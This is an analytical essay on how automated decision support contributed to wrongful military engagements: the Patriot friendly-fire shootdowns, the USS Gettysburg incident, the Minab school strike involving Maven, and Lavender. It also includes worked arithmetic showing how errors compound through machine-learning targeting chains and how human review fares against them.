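The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link and could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to obtain. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although the Tornado's transponder might not have answered in Mode 1 either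 if it had lost all power. The missing data link probably mattered more. The board believed that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", which here meant without its own link to headquarters. People still made the decision to fire.

Several simple measures could have stopped the error earlier. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Planners could have taken the Patriot batteries into account when routing returning aircraft. The Patriot crew could also have waited to fire, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting is dangerous if the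 track really is a missile aimed at the battery.

US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluding that the crew had followed existing procedures (U.S. Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both conclusions are compatible with the British findings, but a response based only on them would repair the transponders and leave the broad criteria in place.

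### An order to get ready that fired a missile

A second Patriot shootdown in the same war killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how a precaution adopted after the loss of the Tornado contributed to it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, and led the human-factors study that the Army commissioned after the two shootdowns.

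After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes, but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with what appeared to be a valid target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

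By Hawley's account, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not cancelled the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and influenced by hindsight. The precaution had a design fault regardless of who was on duty, because the step that prepared a launcher was also the last step before it fired. Separate controls for "ready" and "fire", or a prominent reminder of the mode on the director's screen, would have given him a better chance of noticing the difference.

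After this second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more missiles came.

### Crews trained to trust the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that during the invasion Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

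Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 82% of its 11 engagements were against enemy targets. It shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low error rate per aircraft produces a substantial share of wrong engagements. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million opportunities, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two.

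The board identified three shortfalls: Mode 4 IFF performed poorly, as many exercises had already shown; systems did not share an air picture; and operation was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. The board said that this automatic approach would suit heavy missile attacks, but that operators needed more control in Iraq in 2003.

Hawley traces the reliance on automatic mode back to Patriot's design. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. Hawley's early studies found its algorithms too brittle to handle ambiguous cases reliably, and the first instructions for using Patriot against aircraft were to avoid automatic mode. The Army gained great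 confidence in that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. It then reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training.

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the likely consequences. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Hawley therefore has a personal interest in this explanation, but the British board and the Defense Science Board both reached similar conclusions about training.

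An Army general asked Hawley how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley had no easy answer. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", because the crew has no basis for disagreeing with it. Experiments on automation bias test that claim more directly than accidents can.

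The Army changed its training, and crews now practise cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still left these jobs before they were fully proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He would keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

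### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other missile missed. The cruiser's crew on watch had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that US forces had been bombing that night.

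The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigation found that Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The network was working again by shortly after nine o'clock, more than two hours before the shooting, so this outage alone cannot explain the mistake. The IFF equipment had also broken down repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it.

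The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes further problems as the jets flew back. The watch changed in the ship's combat information centre while a landing helicopter reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar. The IFF system malfunctioned again, and so did the radar on the fleet's airborne surveillance aircraft. The ship's screens showed the Super Hornets as "unknown".

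That label was accurate, but in the next step the crew wrongly concluded that the unknown contacts were hostile. They thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they expected Link 16 and IFF to identify any that had not. A missing friendly mark would have been strong evidence of an enemy if those systems had been reliable, but both were faulty, which made the evidence much weaker.

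The crew also had a poor grasp of the night's plan. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The ship had worked with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. That night, the Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain.

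Investigators nevertheless concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports. They found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but did not challenge one another as their training required. The captain had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

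The error continued after the shooting started. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of faults and the $55 million the Navy later spent correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Perhaps the Navy meant that no fault made the ship fire by itself. The failed equipment helps explain why the jets looked unknown, but people made the decision to shoot at them.

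### Rules, links, displays and people

| Shootdown | Rules | Data links and IFF | Display and controls | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Every track from Iran began as "assumed enemy" | Military code, probably from another aircraft | Large screens lacked altitude | Nobody checked the reports of a descent |
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria were too broad | No IFF reply, no direct link to headquarters | Screen showed an incoming missile | Crew had learned to fire early and trust the system |
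| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode allowed a launch without a further order | Interference created a false track | Making a launcher ready also released it to fire | Director overlooked or did not know the mode |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | No specific fault in published accounts | Unreliable Link 16 and IFF | Friendly jets appeared as "unknown" | Crew misunderstood the plan, and others did not intervene |

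The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of bad rules, because the software would have given the same label to any aircraft with that flight profile and no IFF reply. The F/A-18 shootdown was mainly a failure of controls. An ambiguous order did harm only because making a launcher ready also allowed it to fire. On Vincennes, people made the error and the display made it harder to notice. Data links contributed most on Gettysburg, but they had been failing for so long that the crew should have given little weight to a missing signal.

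Official blame does not reliably reflect these differences. The correct altitude was on a console near the Vincennes captain, yet Crowe and Crist both defended his decision, arguing that he had to rely on his team. Gettysburg's captain also received poor support from his team, but investigators judged him harshly. Unlike Gettysburg, Vincennes was in a gun battle, and the Navy's expectations may also have changed after 36 more years of using Aegis.

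Not every friendly-fire loss should be counted against automation. The Defense Science Board mentions a third incident in 2003, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. An American fighter pilot shot down over Iran in 2026 had already lost a jet about a month earlier in a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). The Kuwaiti incident resembles the Tornado shootdown if a missile battery's computer mislabelled the jet, but has little to do with decision-support software if a Kuwaiti pilot misidentified it by eye. Without evidence of who identified the jet and how, the case should not count for or against automation.

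### What carries over to machine learning

None of the traced shootdowns involved modern machine learning. The software used programmed rules or displayed identities that people had entered, so these cases cannot show how often a learned classifier would mislabel an aircraft. Such a classifier might have done better in 1988, when the airliner's steady climb, civilian code and position inside a known air corridor all indicated a civilian flight.

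But a learned classifier would depend on the same transponders and data links. It too would have received no IFF reply from the Tornado, and a false track caused by interference could mislead it as easily as it could mislead a set of rules. Its output would reach the captain through the same screens and voice circuits. Replacing one component would not have repaired most of the faults in the table.

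A learned classifier could make a shootdown harder to investigate. The British board could examine Patriot's missile criteria and see that they were too broad. If a neural network had made the same mistake, investigators would have needed the exact model version, its input data at each moment and a record of what it displayed, so that they could rerun it with small changes and see which ones altered the label. Vincennes's tapes preserved the equivalent information for Aegis, so investigators could establish that the airliner was climbing.

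## How errors add up along the chain

In most of those shootdowns, several modest faults combined. A targeting chain that uses machine learning can fail the same way, even if each component looks accurate on its own. An invented example with 10,000 vehicles shows how the errors grow from one step to the next.

### Precision and base rates

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends partly on how common the target is:

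precision = true alarms / all alarms = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here r is the share of launchers the classifier finds, f is the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, the share of all the vehicles that are launchers.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers. The classifier finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. It labels 95% of all vehicles correctly, but its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is only 16% because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to one.

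On a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. A supplier could quote that figure honestly, but it would be of little use to a commander watching a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied chains of programs that find and repair security flaws in code. They point out that the base rate is usually unknown, so they vary it in simulations.

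Now suppose it snows, and the classifier finds only 70% of launchers and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles. It produces 70 true alarms and 990 false ones, and precision falls to 6.6%. Most of that drop comes from the extra false alarms. If the classifier had missed more launchers without raising more false alarms, precision would have fallen only to 12%.

### What a reviewer can repair

A human reviewer now checks every alarm and keeps 95% of the true ones. The table shows the results if the reviewer removes 80% of the false alarms, and if time pressure cuts that to 30%.

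| Conditions | False alarms removed | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No review | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Familiar | 80% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Familiar | 30% | 90 | 347 | 21% |
| Snow | No review | 70 | 990 | 6.6% |
| Snow | 80% | 67 | 198 | 25% |
| Snow | 30% | 67 | 693 | 8.8% |

Even the careful reviewer approves slightly more false alarms than true alarms. The reviewer's rates are invented, though experiments on human oversight have measured actual rates. Review also cannot recover the 5 launchers the classifier missed in familiar conditions or the 30 it missed in snow.

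### Why stage error rates do not simply multiply

A common way to estimate the reliability of a chain is to multiply the success rates of its stages. *PASC* (2026), a paper on text-processing software, gives the example of three stages that are each right 90% of the time, for a joint rate of 0.9³, or 72.9%. The multiplication is valid only if the stages err independently, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Without that assumption, the joint rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no two stages err on the same case, to 90%, if all three err on the same cases.

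Shared failures therefore don't reduce the chain's success rate when every stage has to be right, but they do serious harm when one stage is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because both stages then fail on the same cases.

Stages that share a sensor often fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found correlated errors in a camera system's estimates of position and velocity, because the system calculates velocity from successive positions. A threat evaluator that counts "close" and "approaching fast" as two reasons for alarm may be reacting to a single position error. A shared database has a similar effect. If the identification software, the no-strike check and the weapon recommender all read the same outdated entry for a building, their outputs will agree but be wrong.

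A shared training set can make separately built classifiers fail on the same images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compares the errors of different types of model trained on the same data. Among models that predicted house prices, errors were positively correlated for every pair, and above 0.7 for some. Image classifiers of similar design also tended to err together, while those of different designs often had only weakly correlated errors. The study used small samples and did not aim for maximum accuracy, so the numbers may not carry over to military classifiers. Still, an army that buys a second classifier as a check should ask what data it was trained on.

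Later stages can also magnify a numerical error. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an upper limit on the final error:

eₙ ≤ Σ εₖ × Lₖ₊₁ × … × Lₙ

Here εₖ is the error that stage k adds, and each L is the largest factor by which a later stage can multiply the error it receives. If three stages each add one metre of error and double whatever they receive, the final error can reach 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 metres, more than half of it from the first stage.

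A rule with a hard threshold at 450 knots has no such limit, because a change of one knot can flip the label. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest reducing this instability with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds to switch a label on and off. An aircraft might be labelled "hostile" above 460 knots and lose the label only below 440. The label would change less often, but a wrong label would also last longer.

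There is little theory for predicting how uncertainty spreads through a chain of learned models. Mezzi and colleagues found that research on uncertainty had concentrated on single models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), a paper on software that reconstructs particle tracks in physics experiments, reports that no theoretical analysis was known for chains of deep-learning models. For now, the safest way to learn a chain's error rate is to measure it from end to end, including the people in it, since CSET advises commanders to consider the human and the machine as a single system.

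### One source counted twice

Fusion software combines several reports into one estimate. In the vehicle example, an alarm is 19 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (95% against 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 19. The first alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%, which is the precision found earlier. A second raises the probability to 78%, and a third to almost 99%.

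But suppose all three reports come from one drone image: the drone unit's own alarm, an intelligence summary that repeats it, and a message from a neighbouring headquarters that read the summary. The correct probability is still 16%, but software that treats the reports as independent will show 99%.

Position estimates can become overconfident in the same way. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes two estimators that start with the same report and take turns sending each other their results. Each time, the receiver treats the incoming estimate as new evidence and adds the reciprocals of the two variances. The stated variance shrinks to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13 of its original value, and approaches zero as the exchanges continue. If the first report had a standard deviation of 100 metres, the stated figure would be about 28 metres after five exchanges, without any new observations of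 the target.

If the software knows which information two estimates share, it can subtract the overlap:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂ − 1/V₀

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and V₀ is the variance of the information they share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) notes that accounting for this shared information can require tracking the pedigree of every piece of information sent or received.

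Sometimes a recipient can't remove an overlap even when it knows about it. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) describes a network in which two members pass on estimates, each based on the same two original sources. The recipient can correct the double count if it also hears from both sources directly, but not if it loses its link to one of the sources.

Covariance intersection avoids false confidence by allowing for the possibility that the estimates it combines share all their information. When two estimates are equally precise, it leaves the variance unchanged, which is right if the second report repeats the first but wastes information if the second is independent. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) reduces this excess caution by using knowledge of which parts of the problem are independent.

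### From a score to a mark on the map

A map symbol usually looks the same whether the software's confidence score was 0.51 or 0.99. Suppose the software is 80% sure that a vehicle is a launcher, 70% sure that it is hostile, and 80% sure that it is still where the last image showed it. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 45%. The map shows a hostile launcher at that spot even though this is more likely to be wrong than right, because each judgement was the best available guess.

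In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) call planning from a single best guess like this brittle. In their example, a kitchen robot's vision model gives a 60% chance that the top shelf is clear and a 95% chance that the bottom one is. If the software turns both scores into "yes", the robot may choose the top shelf and knock over a jar.

Their remedy is to pass on the smallest set of possibilities whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. For the launcher and a threshold of 80%, there would be four:

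- a hostile launcher at that spot (45%)
- a launcher there that isn't hostile (19%)
- a hostile vehicle of another kind there (11%)
- a hostile launcher that has moved (11%)

A commander can read four lines and get an idea of what to check next. Azran and Keren report that the method made plans safer and more successful in their robotics tests. However, they assume that the judgements are independent, which they admit is probably wrong in practice. The percentages are also unreliable if the classifier is poorly calibrated.

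### Labels that return as evidence

Suppose the classifier mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher on Monday, and the software saves "launcher" for that location. On Thursday the classifier flags the same lorry again, and an analyst searching the database finds Monday's report. If the analyst or the software counts that report as a second source, the probability that the lorry is a launcher appears to rise from 16% to 78%, even though the report is the same classifier's earlier mistake. An analyst can discover this only if the database kept the source, time and original image with the label.

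The same loop can damage training data. If developers retrained the classifier on its own unreviewed alarms, 84% of the new "launcher" images would show something else. Even after the careful reviewer's check, the share would be 52%.

Damage assessment can also go wrong if the same software finds the targets and checks the results. Mezzi and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which one classifier finds flaws in code and then judges whether a repair program has fixed them. Suppose the classifier in snow finds 70 of 100 launchers, and strikes destroy 35 of those 70. When it checks the 70 targets again, it finds only 70% of the 35 survivors, or about 25. Analysts count the other 10 or so as destroyed and report 45 kills instead of 35. The error would be smaller if the classifier were better at finding launchers it had already found once.

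### Volume

If a system processes five times as much data at the same error rate, it makes five times as many errors. Manson attributed a fivefold rise in Maven's capacity to language models. In the vehicle example, a rise of that size would increase false alarms from 495 to 2,475, and the careful reviewer would let through 495 of them instead of 99.

The error rate is unlikely to stay constant unless the number of reviewers grows with the number of alarms. At 72 seconds each, checking the original 590 alarms takes about 12 hours. With five times as many alarms, the same staff would have about 14 seconds for each. If the shorter checks cut the share of false alarms removed from 80% to 30%, about 1,730 false alarms get through, more than 17 times as many as before.

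Screening more vehicles can also lower the base rate, because an army probably searches the most suspicious places first. If the next 40,000 vehicles include only 50 launchers, 2% of the alarms they trigger will be correct.

Supporters can fairly reply that a faster system also finds more real launchers. A more accurate system reduces the total harm if the army would have carried out the same number of strikes anyway, but if speed leads to more strikes, the number of mistaken ones can rise even as accuracy improves.

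### When independent sensors and checks help

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that armies don't rely on one sensor or one check. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and the software raises an alarm only when both flag a vehicle as a launcher. The share of other vehicles that both wrongly flag is f² + ρ × f × (1 − f), where f is each sensor's false-alarm rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Replacing f with the detection rate gives the share of launchers that both find.

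| Correlation of errors | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 91 | 119 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 94 | 354 | 21% |
| 1 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Independent sensors remove 95% of the false alarms, but a correlation of only 0.2 leaves almost five times as many as independence would. The errors of a camera and a radar are usually less correlated than those of two cameras. But Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that faults can combine in ways that undermine fusion, for example when it is foggy and vibration has knocked a sensor out of alignment. They derived such combinations from known single faults, so their work doesn't show how often the combinations occur. They also note that fusion can hide a sensor's failure without identifying which sensor is failing.

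A check on one stage of the chain needs information that does not come from that stage. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves a version of this for designs in which a simple safety layer guards against faults in a machine-learning component. The safety layer can use other machine-learning outputs and keep its guarantee, provided they are independent of the function it is checking. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees only the image the classifier used and the label it gave is less likely to catch an error than one who also has a new radar image or an intercepted message, and time to study it.

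Corroboration has a further cost, because a decision that needs several sensors has to wait for the slowest. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, calculates the average age of the evidence when a rule requires k out of n similar sensors:

average age = d + P × k / (n + 1)

Here d is the transmission delay and P is the time between reports. With three sensors that each report once a minute after a 5-second delay, the evidence is 20 seconds old on average if one report is enough and 50 seconds old if the rule requires all three. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in the first case and 830 metres in the second. The formula assumes independent reporting times, an assumption that fails if the sensors share a congested data link. The extra 30 seconds hardly matter for a parked launcher, but a battery facing an incoming missile may not have time to wait.

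## AI-assisted targeting in war: what the record shows

An outdated entry in a shared database can cause errors at every later step of the decision chain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, American missiles appear to have hit a primary school because of such an entry.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Early tolls were higher, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168.

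The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the two had once shared a compound. Livingstone cites satellite analysis that dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. A December 2025 image in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the school and paintwork that appears to have been done after September 2024. The school was also listed in Iranian business directories.

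Most public information about the American side comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg's sources included officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They spoke anonymously and said they were limited in what they could share.

By their account, US intelligence had listed the site as a military compound years earlier. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and logged comments about it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used in targeting. The database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

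The schedule left little time to notice the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours drawing up lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each one fit the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review had become a routine additional check, though it was never mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the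 Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A reviewer who mapped civilian buildings from current images would have had a good chance of raising them, but one who started from the main database might have seen only a naval facility.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was stale or inconsistent. The officials could not explain why.

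### What outsiders can check

The evidence for these points varies a great deal.

| Point | What outsiders can check | What unnamed officials say |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school | Satellite images of the wall, entrances and playground, and business listings | Some analysts had noticed the changes |
| The missiles were American | Fragments of a Tomahawk, and a statement by the head of Central Command in May | A preliminary review found the US likely responsible by early March |
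| The target data was out of date | The age of the wall, but not the database entry | Officials said so in March and again in September |
| An analyst logged the changes in 2019 | Nothing | Officials told Bloomberg |
| No civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Nothing | Officials told Bloomberg |
| Staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Nothing | Officials told Bloomberg |

Among the claims that depend on officials, the use of outdated data is the best supported, because two news organisations reported it six months apart. In March, the New York Times reported that Central Command had built the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). ARY News also states that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reporting contradicts this. The claim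 about staff expectations rests on Bloomberg's sources alone.

The Pentagon's report could settle most of this, but the public has not seen it. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times, says that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru that drew partly on The Atlantic, says that Washington had still not given the causes of the strike as of 22 November.

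A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished, and a report to a committee does not have to be made public.

### Who or what the different accounts blame

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists. A fixed site like the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance, probably from a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would normally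 have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

Albergotti also goes beyond his evidence when he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. Image comparison might well have found the new wall, but a wall doesn't show that a site is a school, and a person had already noticed the changes in 2019. A language model with access only to the main database would have read the same wrong entry. Much of the article describes what normally happens before a strike, but planners may not have followed that process in a week when they had to finalise a thousand targets.

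The September account gives the same origin for the error as Albergotti's, but adds that some staff then relied too heavily on Maven. This is also a human failing, so the two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, but they imply different remedies. Cleaning up the database would be enough if bad records were the whole problem, but if staff also believed that the software was checking those records, someone has to tell them what it checks or add the missing check.

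A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for data quality or for finding flaws in the data, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract.

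After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Its addition suggests that the check some staff had counted on was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault. The function could also do harm, because it gives staff more reason to leave the checking to Maven without figures for how many stale entries it misses.

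The harshest official finding came on 17 September, when a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times). A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

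The mission based its finding on the legal duty to verify a target, which applies whether a person or a program overlooked the school. Reuters reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources said the facility was chosen because of its database entry. Both accounts may be true, in which case planners failed to verify a second piece of intelligence, and correcting the database entry alone might not have removed the site from consideration.

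### A failure of data and expectation

No public evidence shows that a classifier made an error in Minab. In all of these accounts, the building's identity came from a database entry that people had made and nobody had corrected. A perfectly accurate image classifier could have helped only if someone had run it on the site and compared its answer with the entry. Maven's recommendation may have been reasonable for the naval facility that the entry described. The Pentagon has not released Maven's logs, so a model could still have contributed in some other way, for instance by ranking the site higher than a human planner would have.

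Stale data was a problem long before Maven, and the same kind of mistake destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The new part seems to be that some of the staff thought a machine was checking for stale data. They left that check to Maven, Palantir left it to the government, and the analyst in 2019 may have assumed that a logged remark would reach whoever needed it. Testing each component separately would not have revealed the gap, because none was designed to check the age of an entry.

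A rule could do that job without machine learning, for example by flagging every target whose entry nobody has compared with a new satellite image in the past year. A list built over decades would produce many flags, but perhaps not too many to check. If an analyst needed 15 minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or ten hours for a team of 25, which fits within the usual review period of 24 to 48 hours. The analyst would have to compare the whole site, because checking only that the building was still standing could leave a wrong label in place with a newer review date.

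### Lavender

The software in Minab apparently passed on a label that people had assigned to a building, whereas in Gaza, by one account, a model assigned the labels itself and applied them to people.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham described an Israeli military targeting system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the military had trained it on information about known militants, and that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a chat group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

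Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had a link to Hamas. The officers said that the military then approved the system for wide use, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement could exist alongside 20-second reviews, since officers may not follow it. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant contradicts the officers' account, and neither side has published data that would show who is right.

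If the officers are right, a 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That rate holds only for the threshold in force when staff took the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, and one officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where commanders set it. The rate also depends on what counts as a link to Hamas, which ran Gaza's civil administration as well. Abraham reports that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry whom the officer did not regard as militants. A model trained on such examples may mark a civil defence worker, and a checker who uses the same loose definition will count the result as correct.

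The short review would have done little to reduce these errors. Checking that the target is a man can catch a phone that has passed to a woman, but it can't distinguish a militant from his brother or from a policeman with similar contacts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

### A correct detection in Barisha

Software can also contribute to a wrongful strike without making a mistake. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes what happened to three men in a vehicle about 300 metres away. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

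Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected the vehicle, which no human had noticed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle and killed two of the men. The third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's history of the project.

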